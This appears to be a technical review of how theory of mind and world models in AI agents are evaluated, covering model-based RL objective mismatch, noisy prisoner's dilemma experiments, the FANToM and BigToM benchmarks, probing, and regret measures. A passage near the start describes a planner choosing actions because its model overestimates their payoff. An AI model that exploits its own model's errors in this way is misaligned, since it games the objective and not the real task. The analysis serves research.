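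Lambert and colleagues trained 1,000 models for a simulated cart that has to balance a pole and 2,400 for a simulated running animal. Models that better predicted recordings of expert performance also tended to earn more reward, but there was no clear trend on data covering the full range of possible situations. They then adjusted only the last layer of one cart model, about 1% of its parameters, to lower its reward without making its predictions worse. The reward fell from 176 to 98, while the model's accuracy on its test data improved slightly. Most of the planned movements stayed much the same, but a small change in the predictions altered the plan at one critical moment. This resembles the stag hunt, where an error matters only if it pushes the estimate past the threshold.

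Planning adds a risk that the three games don't have. A planner searches for the action with the best predicted result, so it may pick an action because the model overestimates its result. A system that negotiated this way might choose the offer whose chance of acceptance its model of the seller most overestimates, even if the model were accurate on average across all possible offers.

Accurate models come with a weak theoretical guarantee. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) cites a bound on the gap between the total reward a policy would earn according to the model and what it earns in reality. One part of the bound is the square root of the model's average error multiplied by √2·γ·R/(1 − γ)², where R is the largest possible reward per step and γ is the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards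 count. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the multiplier is about 14,000, but no policy can earn more than 100 in total, so the average error would have to fall below roughly 0.00005 for the bound to rule anything out. A second part grows as the policy departs from the one that collected the data, which usually happens as a policy improves.

Wei and colleagues reviewed 46 papers that propose solutions. Some correct for the mismatch between the training data and the situations the policy meets, some derive the training goals of both the model and the policy from a single inference problem, and others train the model through the planner. The most common approach requires only that the model assign the right values to actions, even if it is wrong about the world in other respects. In *Mismatched No More*, Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021) trained the model and policy on a shared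 objective, and the policy learned to avoid situations where the model's predictions look unrealistic. Their system performed about as well as earlier ones and better on some tasks that require a lot of exploration.

These remedies work by giving up some of the separation that Gurney wants. Lambert and colleagues gave more weight to errors near the best path through the task. This let the system learn from less data, but the designer had to know the best path in advance, and a model trained this way is a poor starting point for a different task. Similarly, a model of sellers tuned to one style of bargaining could be a poor starting point for another.

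The mismatch between prediction and task success persists in recent systems. In *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026), three training runs on a pushing task had similar prediction losses, between 0.0089 and 0.0103, but their success rates ranged from 78% to 92%. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) tested language-model agents on text-based tasks, with some trained to predict the true next observation and others trained on mismatched observations. The mismatched training lowered prediction accuracy by 15.3% to 61.6%, but success on the first attempt differed by at most 2.75%.

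Prediction still matters for action. *How Latent Transition Geometry Matters for Planning in World Models* (2026) reports that the strongest distortion of its models made both prediction and control worse in all nine settings. Models with similar prediction errors still differed in success, and which did better depended on the task. Prediction probably has to be good enough for the task, and beyond that point where the errors fall matters more than their average size. Direct evidence on how much prediction helps is scarce. According to *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (2026), no robotics benchmark yet compares a system that plans from predictions with a matched system that acts directly, ability by ability.

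### When the policy decides what the agent learns

In all these cases an evaluator can score belief and policy separately. That becomes harder when the agent's own actions determine what it observes. Kaelbling and colleagues do not distinguish actions that change the world from actions that gather information, because in general every action does both. A robot that stops to ask the way arrives later, and a robot that drives into a dead end learns that the route is blocked. The rule that updates the agent's belief also takes the agent's action as an input.

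In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the strategy tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. A player who always defects against it earns 5 points in the first round and 1 in each later round, or 104 over a hundred rounds. Cooperating throughout would have earned 300. Yet from the second round on, the defector can predict "defect" every time and always be right. It never finds out that its opponent would have answered cooperation with cooperation. An evaluator who scored only the defector's predictions of its opponent's actual moves would give it almost full marks.

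Mahadew and Shock (2026), in *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, built agents that have to learn how an opponent responds when its actions don't always match its intentions. They used the same prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and flipped each player's intended action with a fixed probability, the noise level, so a defection could be hostile or accidental. One agent treated the opponent's intention as a hidden state and the executed action as evidence of it. A simpler agent treated every executed action as intended. Both played 5,000 rounds in each of 30 runs at noise levels from 0 to 0.25, against copies of themselves and against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat.

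The intention-inferring agent decides whether to forgive by Bayes' rule. Suppose that the noise level is 0.10 and that the agent has learned to expect intended cooperation with probability 0.907 after a round in which both cooperated. If it now sees a defection, the probability that the opponent meant to cooperate is

(0.10 × 0.907) / (0.10 × 0.907 + 0.90 × 0.093) ≈ 0.52,

so an accident is slightly more likely than hostility. The agent has to learn the figure of 0.907 from experience. Both agents therefore chose actions partly for their expected payoff and partly for the information they would yield about the opponent.

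Mahadew and Shock then removed the drive to seek information. Against tit-for-tat at a noise level of 0.10, the complete intention-inferring agent had achieved mutual cooperation in about 70% of rounds. Without the drive, neither agent exceeded 20%, and the one that represented intentions did slightly worse than the one that did not. Representing intentions correctly did not help on its own, because the agent no longer took the actions that would have taught it how its opponent responds.

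This result shows that changing only how an agent chooses its actions can stop it from learning about the other player. An engineer who attached a new policy to an existing estimator might therefore damage the estimates too. The result doesn't show that accurate beliefs are useless, because the agent's beliefs were probably poor. It kept the right categories and noise level but lacked good evidence about its opponent. The main results are scores and cooperation rates, which don't separately measure how often the agent identified an intention correctly.

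Representing intentions also improved payoff less than it improved cooperation. In shorter runs that Mahadew and Shock used to choose their settings, the two complete agents each earned 2.57 per round against tit-for-tat at a noise level of 0.10, although their cooperation rates were 0.63 and 0.57. The comparison also favours the intention-inferring agent, because Mahadew and Shock gave the true noise level only to that agent. They acknowledge that a simpler agent with a suitable allowance for noise recovers much of the advantage.

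### When the other player responds

A robot's location does not depend on what the robot believes about it, but a person's intentions may depend on how the agent inferring them has treated that person. Mahadew and Shock found an effect of this dependence when two intention-inferring agents played each other. Cooperation was about 60% at a noise level of 0.10 but only 25% at 0.15, where these agents scored below the simpler ones. Cooperation did not fall in this way against tit-for-tat, which holds no beliefs.

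The agents could still tell accidents from hostility. At the higher noise level, a cooperative partner would produce a forgivable pattern over five rounds 97.3% of the time, and a hostile one only 2.7% of the time. But after a cooperative round, each agent now put the probability that the other would intend to cooperate at only 0.761. The chance of that intention lasting through the agents' five-round planning horizon was 0.761⁵, or about 0.26, compared with 0.61 at the lower noise level. When an agent retaliated, its partner correctly recognised the hostility and retaliated too. Better recognition of intentions did not prevent this spiral and probably helped to sustain it.

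Agents' initial beliefs about their partners also influenced how those partners behaved. In a separate test at a noise level of 0.15, agents cooperated 26% of the time when they began with neutral expectations, 14% when they began by expecting defection, and 71% when they began by expecting conditional cooperation. A pessimistic pair and an optimistic pair might each end up with accurate beliefs, because their initial beliefs had helped to make their partners behave as expected. An accuracy score would then give little indication of which pair had reasoned well at the start.

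The value of inferring intentions also depended on the opponent and the game. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats a move after a high payoff and switches after a low one. A player who keeps defecting against it alternates between payoffs of 5 and 1, for an average of 3, the same as mutual cooperation. Both of Mahadew and Shock's agents learned to exploit this strategy, but the intention-inferring agent took longer because it was more forgiving, and it scored slightly lower. In a noisy stag hunt, the advantage of inferring intentions largely disappeared.

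Repetition explains why the stag hunt result differs from the three-game example, where beliefs mattered in the stag hunt but not in the prisoner's dilemma. In a single round, a player needs to know only what the other will do now. Over many rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, the player also has to decide whether to punish or forgive a defection. Mahadew and Shock argue that this decision matters less in the stag hunt, because neither hunter gains by exploiting a partner who cooperates. Their study covers only artificial agents with two actions each, so it doesn't establish how often such effects occur among people or language models.

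### Policies without a separate model

Some agents have no state estimator for an evaluator to examine. A policy can be a rule that maps history directly to action, such as "copy the other player's last move". Riemer and colleagues point out that learning systems with and without explicit models can express the same behaviour, so an agent can adapt perfectly to a partner without containing a description of the partner's mind. Gurney cites simulations in which simple machines with a fixed number of states evolved together to cooperate, coordinate and fight. It makes little sense to ask what such a machine believes about its opponent. An evaluator can ask a language model this question, but the answer may be unrelated to how the model chooses its actions.

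*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent which performs well enough across a sufficiently diverse set of goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. Anyone who knows the agent's policy and goals can recover that model. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents with incomplete information in environments that involve chance. The recovered model need not be a separate component that an engineer could remove or replace.

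The idea is similar to changing the value of the hare until the hunter switches to the stag. An observer can infer a great deal about what she expects of her partner from her choices across many games with known payoffs, but little from a single choice. The result doesn't apply to an agent that does well against one opponent in one game, such as the player who beats Rock by always playing Paper. It also doesn't automatically cover other people, who may change their behaviour while the agent is learning to predict them.

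## How is the accuracy of inferred mental states measured?

Gurney puts epistemic accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1 but leaves its measurement to later work. To measure it, researchers must decide what the system should infer about the other person, establish the right answer, and find a way to obtain the system's estimate. Each of these decisions can change the score considerably.

### What the system has to infer

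BigToM is a set of tests that Gandhi and colleagues built in 2023 from a common template of causes and effects. In one of its stories, a barista named Noor fills a jug with oat milk for a customer who asked for it. A co-worker who didn't hear the order swaps the oat milk for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version of the story but not in the other. An evaluator can ask what Noor believes is in the jug, what she will do next or, given a description of what she did, what she must have believed.

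These questions produce very different scores. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) lists results in which GPT-4 was right about both versions of a story 97% of the time for questions about belief and 79% for questions about the next action. When GPT-4 had to work back from an action to a belief, it scored 40%, compared with 25% for guessing between two options. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the spread shows that a single "theory of mind score" would have meant little. Working backwards is harder because the system has to consider both what Noor may have seen and what she may have believed.

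Desires and intentions are harder to establish than beliefs. An evaluator can largely work out what Noor thinks is in the jug from what she has seen, but not how much she cares about getting the order right. Mahadew and Shock could define intention exactly in their noisy prisoner's dilemma, as the move an agent chose before chance altered it. Outside such games, an evaluator has to decide whether "intention" means a goal, a plan or the next step, and a system can be right about the goal and wrong about the plan.

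### Where the right answer comes from

The simplest target is a program that the evaluator wrote. If the program plays Rock with probability 0.6, the evaluator can compare a forecast with that probability as well as with the moves the program actually played. But such a program has no beliefs, so it provides a right answer only about behaviour, unless the evaluator also gives it an explicit belief or goal.

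The writer of a story decides what each character has seen, but the characters' beliefs don't always follow from that as clearly as the writer intended. FANToM, a test that Kim and colleagues published in 2023, uses small talk between people who join and leave a conversation and so end up knowing different things. In one conversation, Collin explains his family's New Year's Eve tradition while Elena is there. After Elena leaves, Nina comes in and says she is back, and Collin greets her as Elena. According to the answer key, Collin believes Nina doesn't know about the tradition, since she wasn't there when he explained it. A language model answered that Collin thinks she does know, apparently because he has mistaken her for Elena. That answer was marked wrong, though it seems at least as good as the official one.

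No writer decides what real people think, so the evaluator has to ask them. A person's own report is the most direct evidence, but people misremember what they thought before they learned the outcome. They may also have reasons to mislead, like the car seller who hopes nobody will find out about the gearbox. The evaluator can reduce both problems by collecting reports privately, before the outcome is known, but this won't help when people are wrong about their own motives.

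*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) instead calculated what an observer ought to infer. In its example, a student leaves his office to buy lunch from a food truck. He can see the Korean truck, but he walks past it and around a building, where he finds the Lebanese truck. He then goes back to the Korean truck. People who watch this judge that he wanted Mexican food most and expected to find the Mexican truck around the corner, although the scene has no Mexican truck.

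Baker and colleagues modelled the student as an agent in a partially observable decision process, like the robot in the office building, and then ran the model in reverse:

Pr(B, D, P, S | A) ∝ Pr(A | B₁, D) · Pr(B₁ | P, B₀) · Pr(P | S) · Pr(B₀, D, S).

From right to left, the observer starts with how plausible each combination of initial belief B₀, desires D and situation S is. The observer then works out what the student could see (P), how this would change his belief to B₁, and how likely someone with that belief and those desires would be to take the action A. Combinations that make his path likely gain probability. For example, suppose that he has just seen the Lebanese truck, and that the observer thinks it equally likely that his favourite is Lebanese or Mexican. If a lover of Lebanese food would turn back 5% of the time and a lover of Mexican food 90% of the time, turning back raises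 the probability of Mexican to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.05), or about 0.95. (These numbers are invented.)

Across 73 such scenarios, the model's inferences correlated with the average judgements of 16 people at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. A version in which the student always knew where the trucks were could not predict the belief judgements at all. But a simple rule that linked the direction of the student's movement to people's ratings, without representing any mental states, reached 0.77 for beliefs and 0.62 for desires. In a second experiment, people had to infer the positions of three hidden food carts from someone's path. The rule reached only 0.61 on this task, even after Baker and colleagues refitted the rule to it, while the full model reached 0.91. A system can therefore match people's judgements about beliefs in one set of situations without representing beliefs.

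An ideal observer shows what is reasonable to infer, which may differ from what is true. If the student loved Lebanese food but turned back because he remembered an old quarrel with the cook, the estimate of 0.95 would be reasonable but wrong. An evaluator should probably use the ideal observer to judge a system's reasoning, but needs to know what the student thought to judge whether the system understood him. The calculation also assumes that the student pursues his desires fairly efficiently. Baker and colleagues left out five of their original 78 scenarios because they showed behaviour that no rational agent would produce. Armstrong and Mindermann's result means that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, but it will fail more often for real people than for a triangle on a screen.

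### Scoring a forecast

Evaluators usually ask a question and mark the answer right or wrong, which doesn't measure how confident the system was. For example, if an opponent always plays Rock, one system might give Rock, Paper and Scissors probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, while another gives them 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Both systems would get full marks because both name Rock as the most likely move.

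The Brier score distinguishes the two forecasts by adding up the squared differences between each forecast and what happened, counting the move that was played as 1 and the others as 0. The more confident forecast scores (0.9 − 1)² + 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.015, and the other scores 0.16 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.24. Lower scores are better, and the second score is 16 times as high as the first. Yet Paper is the best response to both forecasts, with an expected payoff of 0.85 under the first and 0.4 under the second. Two players who acted on these forecasts would both play Paper and win the same amount.

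The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probabilities they actually hold. If the true probabilities are qᵢ and the forecast is pᵢ, the expected score is

Σ(pᵢ − qᵢ)² + 1 − Σqᵢ².

The forecaster controls only the first sum, which is smallest when every pᵢ equals qᵢ. Rewarding forecasters instead with the probability they gave to the actual move encourages exaggeration. Against an opponent who plays Rock with probability 0.6 and the other moves with probability 0.2 each, an honest forecast would earn 0.44 on average, but claiming to be certain of Rock would earn 0.6.

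Against the same opponent, the forecast of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 has an average Brier score of 0.56, and the forecast of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 has a worse average of 0.695. But in any round where the opponent plays Rock, the overconfident forecast scores better. An evaluator therefore needs many rounds, or a scripted opponent whose probabilities are known.

### Whether the answers agree

In most of their tests for *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-4o's answers with one another rather than with a correct answer about someone's mental state. They argue that a system with theory of mind should use the same principles to predict what people will do and to infer what they were thinking, whatever the setting.

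One study uses two small worlds, ContainerWorld and MovieWorld. In ContainerWorld, Jason stands beside a closed box, about 50 steps from a covered basket. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. Jason can't see inside, but he has beliefs about the contents and likes at least one of the fruits. He opens one container. In MovieWorld, a visitor to a foreign film festival chooses between a film that starts in 5 minutes and one that starts in 90. The visitor has beliefs about the films' genres and likes action, romance or both. Waiting replaces walking, and every situation in one world has an exact counterpart in the other.

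Muchovej and colleagues tested GPT-4o on all 243 combinations of beliefs, desires and actual contents. They measured its forecasts by the probabilities it gave to "box" and "basket" as the next word of its answer. In ContainerWorld, these forecasts best matched a rule-based model of human reasoning that combines beliefs, desires and effort. The task was easy because this model chooses the nearby box 85% of the time, but GPT-4o's forecasts matched the model better than they matched a rule that always chooses the box. In MovieWorld, the same model was still the best match, but the fit was weaker.

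If GPT-4o had applied the same principles in both worlds, its answers in the two should have correlated almost perfectly. Only its inferences about beliefs came reasonably close, at 0.78. The correlation was 0.48 for its predictions of actions, 0.39 for its joint inferences about beliefs and desires, and 0.18 for its inferences about desires. Some of the mismatch may be sensible, because an 85-minute wait is a bigger sacrifice than a 50-step walk, and Muchovej and colleagues do not report how closely people's own answers would match across the two worlds. The bigger sacrifice could explain some of the difference in predicted actions. It is a weaker explanation for the difference in inferred desires, because someone who makes a sacrifice to reach a romance film shows a taste for romance whether they walk or wait.

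They then checked whether GPT-4o's answers were consistent within each world. Suppose that Jason likes only apples, and that GPT-4o gives a probability of 0.8 that he will cross the room if he thinks the box holds only oranges, and 0.1 if he thinks it holds apples (these numbers are again invented). If he does cross the room, and the two beliefs were equally likely beforehand, these predictions imply a probability of 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1), or about 0.89, that he thinks the box holds only oranges. Muchovej and colleagues compared the inferences implied by GPT-4o's action predictions with the ones it made when asked directly. In a more lenient test, which doesn't assume that GPT-4o reasons by Bayes' rule, they checked only whether the mental state it inferred would lead it to predict the action that Jason took.

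GPT-4o fell short of near-perfect agreement on both tests in both worlds. Muchovej and colleagues conclude that its action predictions are unrelated to its inferences about mental states, but imperfect agreement alone doesn't show that. They also tested only one model, in November 2024. The method is still useful because when two answers contradict each other, at least one must be wrong, and the evaluator can tell this without knowing what Jason thinks. But it can't establish accuracy, since a system with a consistently mistaken theory of people would pass.

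FANToM also checks whether a system's answers agree with each other, but it marks them against an answer key. For each piece of information that someone in a conversation missed, the evaluator asks what a participant believes about it, which participants could answer a question about it, and which of them have access to it. On the strictest score, a system gets credit for a conversation only if it answers all of these correctly. The best model in 2023, GPT-4, scored 12.3%, while graduate students in the original study scored 87.5%. An informal re-run in 2026 used 174 of the 870 sets of questions. GPT-5.5 scored 67.4%, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60%.

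The strict score probably makes the remaining gap look larger than it is. If each conversation had five questions and errors were independent, a system would need to answer about 92% of individual questions correctly to score 67.4%, and people would need about 97% to score 87.5%. The comparison is also rough, because the human figure comes from the earlier study and a small language model graded the new answers. The models did better when they had to say what one person believed than when they had to list everyone who knew something, whereas people scored about the same on every type of question. This suggests that people answer from a single picture of who knows what, and that the models don't do so reliably.

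### Right or wrong for the wrong reasons

A system can answer a question about beliefs correctly without working out what anyone believes. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, asked a small language model what one character thinks another character thinks about the colour of a cup. When the text mentioned only one colour, the model was right 94% of the time. When it mentioned both the mistaken colour and the real one, accuracy fell to 28%, below the 50% expected from guessing between the two, because the model tended to give the real colour. A system can pass the one-colour version by repeating the only colour in the text, so the 94% score is almost no evidence that the model tracks beliefs.

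The best-known demonstration of this kind is from 2023. Several language models could correctly predict that Sam, who finds an opaque bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", would think it contained chocolate. When the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, the models still predicted that Sam would think it contained chocolate. He took such failures as evidence that the models had not grasped the principle behind the task.

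Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, are more cautious about what altered stories show. They cite a later experiment in which people also did worse on the altered stories, though the models did worse still. A system might fail because of a gap in its physical reasoning, if it doesn't connect transparency with seeing. The wording can also mislead. If a story adds that Sam can't smell or taste what is in a transparent bag, a reader may wonder why the writer mentioned this and conclude that Sam must be relying on the label. Hu and colleagues recommend that researchers name such extra demands, add control conditions for them, and test people on the same items instead of assuming that people would answer perfectly.

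Published stories also end up in training data, so a model may come to pass the transparent-bag test with no change in how it reasons. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, therefore wrote new stories based on Ullman's alterations. They found that reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering, handled altered stories and changes of wording better. They attribute this to greater robustness in finding the correct answer rather than to a new kind of theory of mind. However, they also treat acting as if one had a skill as equivalent to having it, which makes the two explanations hard to distinguish. An evaluator who cares about accuracy can count fewer mistakes on unfamiliar stories as a gain under either explanation.

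Much of this dispute is about what should count as theory of mind in a test. Hu and colleagues distinguish giving the same answers as people from reaching them by the same computations. A lookup table, for example, can give the correct product for every pair of numbers it contains without doing any multiplication. Hu and colleagues favour tests of the computation, partly because nobody could list every social situation in which a system might need the right answer.

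An estimate of what Sam believes is epistemically accurate if Sam does believe it, even if most people would have guessed wrong, and regardless of the procedure that produced the estimate. The procedure still matters for predicting whether estimates will stay accurate on other tasks. For example, Baker and colleagues' movement rule matched people's belief judgements in the first experiment but did much worse than the full model on the hidden carts.

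Wagner, Alon and colleagues (*Mind Your Theory*, 2024) object that the usual tests leave out half of the task. Before people reason about someone's beliefs, they have to decide whether to do so and how deeply, such as whether to consider only what Anne thinks or also what Anne thinks Sally thinks. A question such as "What does Anne think Sally believes?" makes that decision for the system. To check this, Wagner and colleagues asked models to name the depth of reasoning required by questions from FANToM and another test. GPT-4o identified the depth almost perfectly, although both tests are hard. This suggests that the questions reveal the depth required and that the difficulty lies in the reasoning.

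If every question forces the system to consider someone's beliefs, the scores can't show whether it would have done so at the right moment. This is a serious problem for Gurney, whose causal model is about when an agent should start reasoning about mental states, but an evaluator who wants to know only how well a system reasons once it has started can accept it. Without such a prompt, a wrong answer would be ambiguous, since the system may have failed to consider Anne's beliefs or may have considered them and reasoned incorrectly.

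### An answer is also an action

Evaluators cannot observe epistemic accuracy directly. They see an answer, a list or a set of probabilities, and producing any of these is itself behaviour, governed by the system's own policy. This complicates Gurney's claim that behaviour, unlike epistemic accuracy, is an unreliable proxy for the quality of social reasoning.

The errors on FANToM show how that policy can distort a score. Models tended to list too few of the people who knew a piece of information, apparently because they required an explicit sign that someone knew it, even when that person had been there to hear it. A model might have correctly judged that the person probably knew, but left the name out because it required more certainty before listing anyone. Changing the instructions could then raise its score without improving its inferences. A proper scoring rule corrects for this only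 if the system is trying to get a good score. A person whose pay depends on the Brier score has a reason to report honest probabilities, but a language model that has only been asked for three numbers may not.

A system's answers to test questions are probably a better guide to its estimates than its offers in a negotiation, because fewer other considerations affect the answers. Evaluators can also narrow down where a mistake arose. *From Belief Inference to Task Action* (2026) does this by testing separately whether systems can infer other people's beliefs from evidence and whether they can use those beliefs when given them.

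Researchers can also measure inferred mental states without using the model's answers, by training a probe, a simple classifier that reads information from the model's internal activity. Zhu and colleagues gave Mistral-7B, a small open model, stories like Noor's, each followed by a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk." They recorded the activity of the model's attention heads, the components that carry information between words, and trained probes to tell from it whether the statement was true and whether Noor believed it. The probes could detect whether the statement was true from many of the heads. They could not detect Noor's belief from most heads, but they could from a group in the middle layers, with more than 80% accuracy.

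When Zhu and colleagues asked the model directly about stories in which the character was mistaken, it answered correctly only 33% of the time. The model therefore contained information about the character's belief even though it usually answered wrongly, and scoring only its answers would have missed this. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) reports similar results from probing models that also process images. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that belief representations are more reliable in larger models and in models trained to follow instructions.

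A probe learns from labelled examples, so it may pick up information that the model never uses. Zhu and colleagues tested for this by pushing the model's activity in the directions their probes had found. Pushing it towards "Noor believes this" barely changed accuracy on the false-belief stories, which went from 33% to 30%. Pushing it towards "Noor believes this and it is false" raised that accuracy to 66%, but lowered accuracy from 95% to 85% on stories where the character was right. In a second model, DeepSeek-7B, the same kind of push raised accuracy on false-belief stories from 47% to 74% and lowered it on true-belief stories from 73% to 63%. The share of stories for which DeepSeek-7B got both versions right only rose from 37% to 38%, so the push seems mostly to have shifted which answer the model tended to give.

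Steele and colleagues studied what such information represents in models that can read "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red" and correctly report both colours. When they copied a small part of a model's internal state from a text about a red cup into one about a blue cup, the answer about Anna's belief changed from blue to red. The same part controlled answers about the real colour just as strongly, so it held a colour without marking it as believed or real. A separate part, active when the model reached the question, determined whether it reported the believed or the real colour. A probe that finds "blue" in the first part therefore does not show that the model attributes a belief about blue to Anna.

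These interventions provide better evidence than a probe alone because they change what the model does. But Steele and colleagues warn that a part of the state that controls an answer when researchers intervene may not be the mechanism the model normally uses, so they ran further checks. Their texts were short and followed a few templates. The researchers take no position on whether such states count as beliefs. The method requires access to a model's internals, which outside evaluators don't have for most leading commercial systems.

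Probes also depend on having the right answers. Researchers label the training examples using the same kinds of stories they use for questions, so a probe trained on an answer key that is wrong about Collin would tend to reproduce the mistake. There is no answer key for the car seller, and a probe of the buyer's system could at most reveal how the system represents the seller's beliefs.

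## How is policy scored apart from inference?

A player can lose points by predicting badly, by ignoring good predictions, or by doing both, so a system's point total alone does not distinguish these causes. Riemer and colleagues separate them by adding a hypothetical player who receives the model's predictions and always plays the best response to them.

### Three measures

Riemer and colleagues report three measures for each model. Prediction accuracy is the share of rounds in which the model correctly predicts the other player's move. Functional regret is the regret per round of the moves the model actually plays. Best-response regret is the regret per round of a hypothetical player who makes the best response to the model's predictions.

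Functional regret minus best-response regret is the payoff the model loses by not acting on its own predictions. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* calls this kind of shortfall a "knowing-doing gap".

Both regrets are in points, so an evaluator can subtract one from the other. Accuracy is a percentage, but in Rock, Paper, Scissors it is easy to convert into points. For example, if the opponent always plays Rock and the model wrongly predicts Scissors, the hypothetical player chooses Rock and ties, which scores 1 point less than a win. If the model wrongly predicts Paper, the hypothetical player chooses Scissors and loses, which scores 2 points less than a win. When both errors are equally common, they lose an average of 1.5 points each, so a model that is wrong in 3.2% of rounds has a best-response regret of 0.032 × 1.5 = 0.048.

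In this game, best-response regret is therefore just accuracy expressed in points. It would add information in the stag hunt, where a wrong estimate lowers the payoff only if the threshold lies between the estimate and the true value.

### The Rock, Paper, Scissors experiment

Riemer and colleagues had each model play at least 30 games of 100 rounds, each against an opponent that repeated a single randomly chosen move. The prompt listed the payoffs and the results of all earlier rounds. They compared the models with a tabular learner, a simple program that keeps a table of what it has seen. It predicts by counting past moves, and it tries each option until it has learned its payoff.

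| Player | Correct predictions | Functional regret | Best-response regret | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLAMA-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.971 | 0.048 | 0.923 |
| LLAMA-2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.857 | 0.119 | 0.738 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.542 | 0.050 | 0.492 |
| Tabular learner | 97.4% | 0.083 | 0.039 | 0.044 |

LLAMA-2 70B's regret of 0.971 is within the margin of error of random play, which loses 1 point per round. If the model had best-responded to its own predictions, it would have lost only 0.048 points per round, so the remaining 0.923 comes from not acting on them.

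The tabular learner also has a small gap, because it starts without the payoffs and has to lose some rounds to learn them. A small gap may therefore come from exploration rather than a fault. LLAMA-2 70B's gap is about 21 times as large, although its prompt contained the payoffs.

These language models date from 2023, and a later one behaved very differently. It was a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning trained to imitate that larger model. Riemer and colleagues found that its functional regret was 0.074, about as low as the tabular learner's. Yet it correctly predicted only 63.7% of the opponent's moves, and best-responding to its predictions would have given a regret of 0.544 per round. Riemer and colleagues call it puzzling that the model played so much better than its predictions would suggest.

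There seems to be no exact rerun of the experiment on models from 2026. The closest match is *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026), which tested Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and gpt-oss in 1,000 repeated games. Each game had two moves and random payoffs between 0 and 10, and the opponent chose its moves with fixed probabilities. The study obtained each model's estimate of those probabilities by asking the model and by training a probe on its internal activity. It then calculated what a best response to each estimate would have earned.

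A best response to the probed estimate would have beaten the model's own play in about 95% of games. Llama 3.1 70B's own play covered 34.4% of the distance between random and optimal play, and a best response to its probed estimate would have covered 96.2% of the remaining distance.

A probe may do some of the estimating itself. Sobotka and colleagues found that a simple predictor trained directly on the record of the game was nearly as accurate as the probe here, since estimating a fixed strategy takes little more than counting moves. The 95% figure therefore doesn't show that the models had an estimate ready to use. But the pattern also held for the estimates the models stated when asked, which involve no probe.

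The gap largely closed for GPT-5.4 mini, a newer commercial model, in games with two moves, but it reopened in games with three. LLAMA-2's near-random play is therefore a poor guide to current systems, though the newer result suggests that the gap can return in slightly harder games.

### Does the task require adaptation?

Low regret shows adaptation only if the test includes opponents who call for different responses, as the player who always chooses Paper illustrates. To check whether a test does, Riemer and colleagues propose drawing two opponents at random, finding the best response to one, and playing it against the other. The expected regret per round measures how much a player loses by treating one opponent like another.

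In the Rock, Paper, Scissors experiment, Paper is the best response to an opponent who always plays Rock, so its regret against that opponent is 0. Against an opponent who always plays Paper, it ties instead of winning, for a regret of 1. Against one who always plays Scissors, it loses instead of winning, for a regret of 2. The three opponents are equally likely, so Paper's expected regret is (0 + 1 + 2)/3 = 1.0 per round. By symmetry, Rock and Scissors have the same expected regret.

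The prisoner's dilemma scores zero on this check if the only opponents are one who always cooperates and one who always defects. Defecting is the best response to both, so a model could have no regret without inferring which opponent it faced. Adding a tit-for-tat opponent would change this.

The score of 1.0 depends on which best response the evaluator picks. The policy "play Paper first, then whatever beats the opponent's last move" is a best response to constant Rock, because against that opponent it plays Paper every time. But over a hundred rounds it falls only 1 point short of the maximum against constant Paper and 2 points short against constant Scissors. The check therefore has to use a best response that ignores the opponent's moves, since one that adapts would make almost any task seem to require no adaptation.

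A model's default action may also happen to be right. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) reports that correctly identifying the opponent helped a model most when the best response was to cooperate. It helped less when the best response was to defect, because the model already preferred to defect when uncertain. Evaluators should therefore include opponents against whom the model's default does badly.

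### Four conditions

The hypothetical player keeps the model's beliefs and replaces its policy. An evaluator can also do the reverse by telling the model the truth about its opponent and letting it choose its own moves. With ordinary play and perfect play, there are four conditions.

The Rock, Paper, Scissors figures that Riemer and colleagues report for LLAMA-3 70B supply all four, although the paper does not set out its results this way. In the condition with true beliefs, the prompt stated the opponent's next move. The numbers are regret per round.

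| | Model's own policy | Best-response policy |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own beliefs | 0.444 | 0.414 |
| True beliefs | 0.238 | 0 |

Each comparison isolates something different:

- With the model's own beliefs, switching to a best-response policy saves 0.030. This is the cost of not acting on its predictions.
- With true beliefs, the same switch saves 0.238. This is what the model loses through its choice of moves even when the prompt tells it what is coming.
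- Under the model's own policy, replacing its beliefs with true ones saves 0.206, which is what accurate information is worth to the model as it actually plays.
- Under a best-response policy, the same replacement saves 0.414, which is what accurate information is worth to a player who uses it fully.

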